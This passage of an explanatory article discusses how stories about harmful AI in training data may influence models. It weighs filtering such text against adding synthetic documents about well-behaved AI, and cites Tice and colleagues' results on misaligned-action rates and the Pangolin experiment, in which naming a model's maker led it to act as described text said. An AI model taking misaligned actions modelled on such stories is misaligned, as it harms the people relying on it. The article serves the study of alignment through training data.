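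AI companies can do much more than writers, because they choose what goes into training. Transformer describes two ways to deal with the stories that already exist. A company could filter them out, which the article acknowledges would mean removing the article too. Or it could label stories of harmful AI as bad and train the model not to imitate them. AI Futures Project also thinks this is the companies' job. It compares asking people not to write about dangerous AI to locking ourselves in a self-driving car whose destination depends on the sum of all human writing, then begging people never to mention Death Valley.

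Adding good examples looks more promising than removing warnings. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after post-training. Also filtering out the other text about AI lowered this only to 7%. However, models trained on the extra documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. AI Futures Project argues that it would be good news if bad stories made models worse, because good stories should then make them better. One organisation has received a $5,000 grant to try this with an "AI fiction publishing house".

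The good examples can also show that AI could be dangerous. Many of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. The researchers suspect this is partly why the documents worked better than filtering, which leaves a model with very little information about such choices. In *2010*, HAL hears the truth about a plan that will destroy him and carries it out anyway, which is roughly the kind of scene they mean.

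Human authors don't have to write most of this material either. Both teams used AI to generate their documents, which don't need to be enjoyable to read. Human readers could also use more detailed stories about a good future with AI, but models and people don't need the same texts. Novelists can keep writing warnings for people while companies produce documents about well-behaved AI for their models.

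Writers might still take the easy precaution of not giving a villain the name of a real AI model. One expert told AI Futures Project that text about a specific model is more of a concern than text about AIs in general, because a later model might identify with it. In the Pangolin experiment, telling the model which company had made it was enough to make it behave as the text described.
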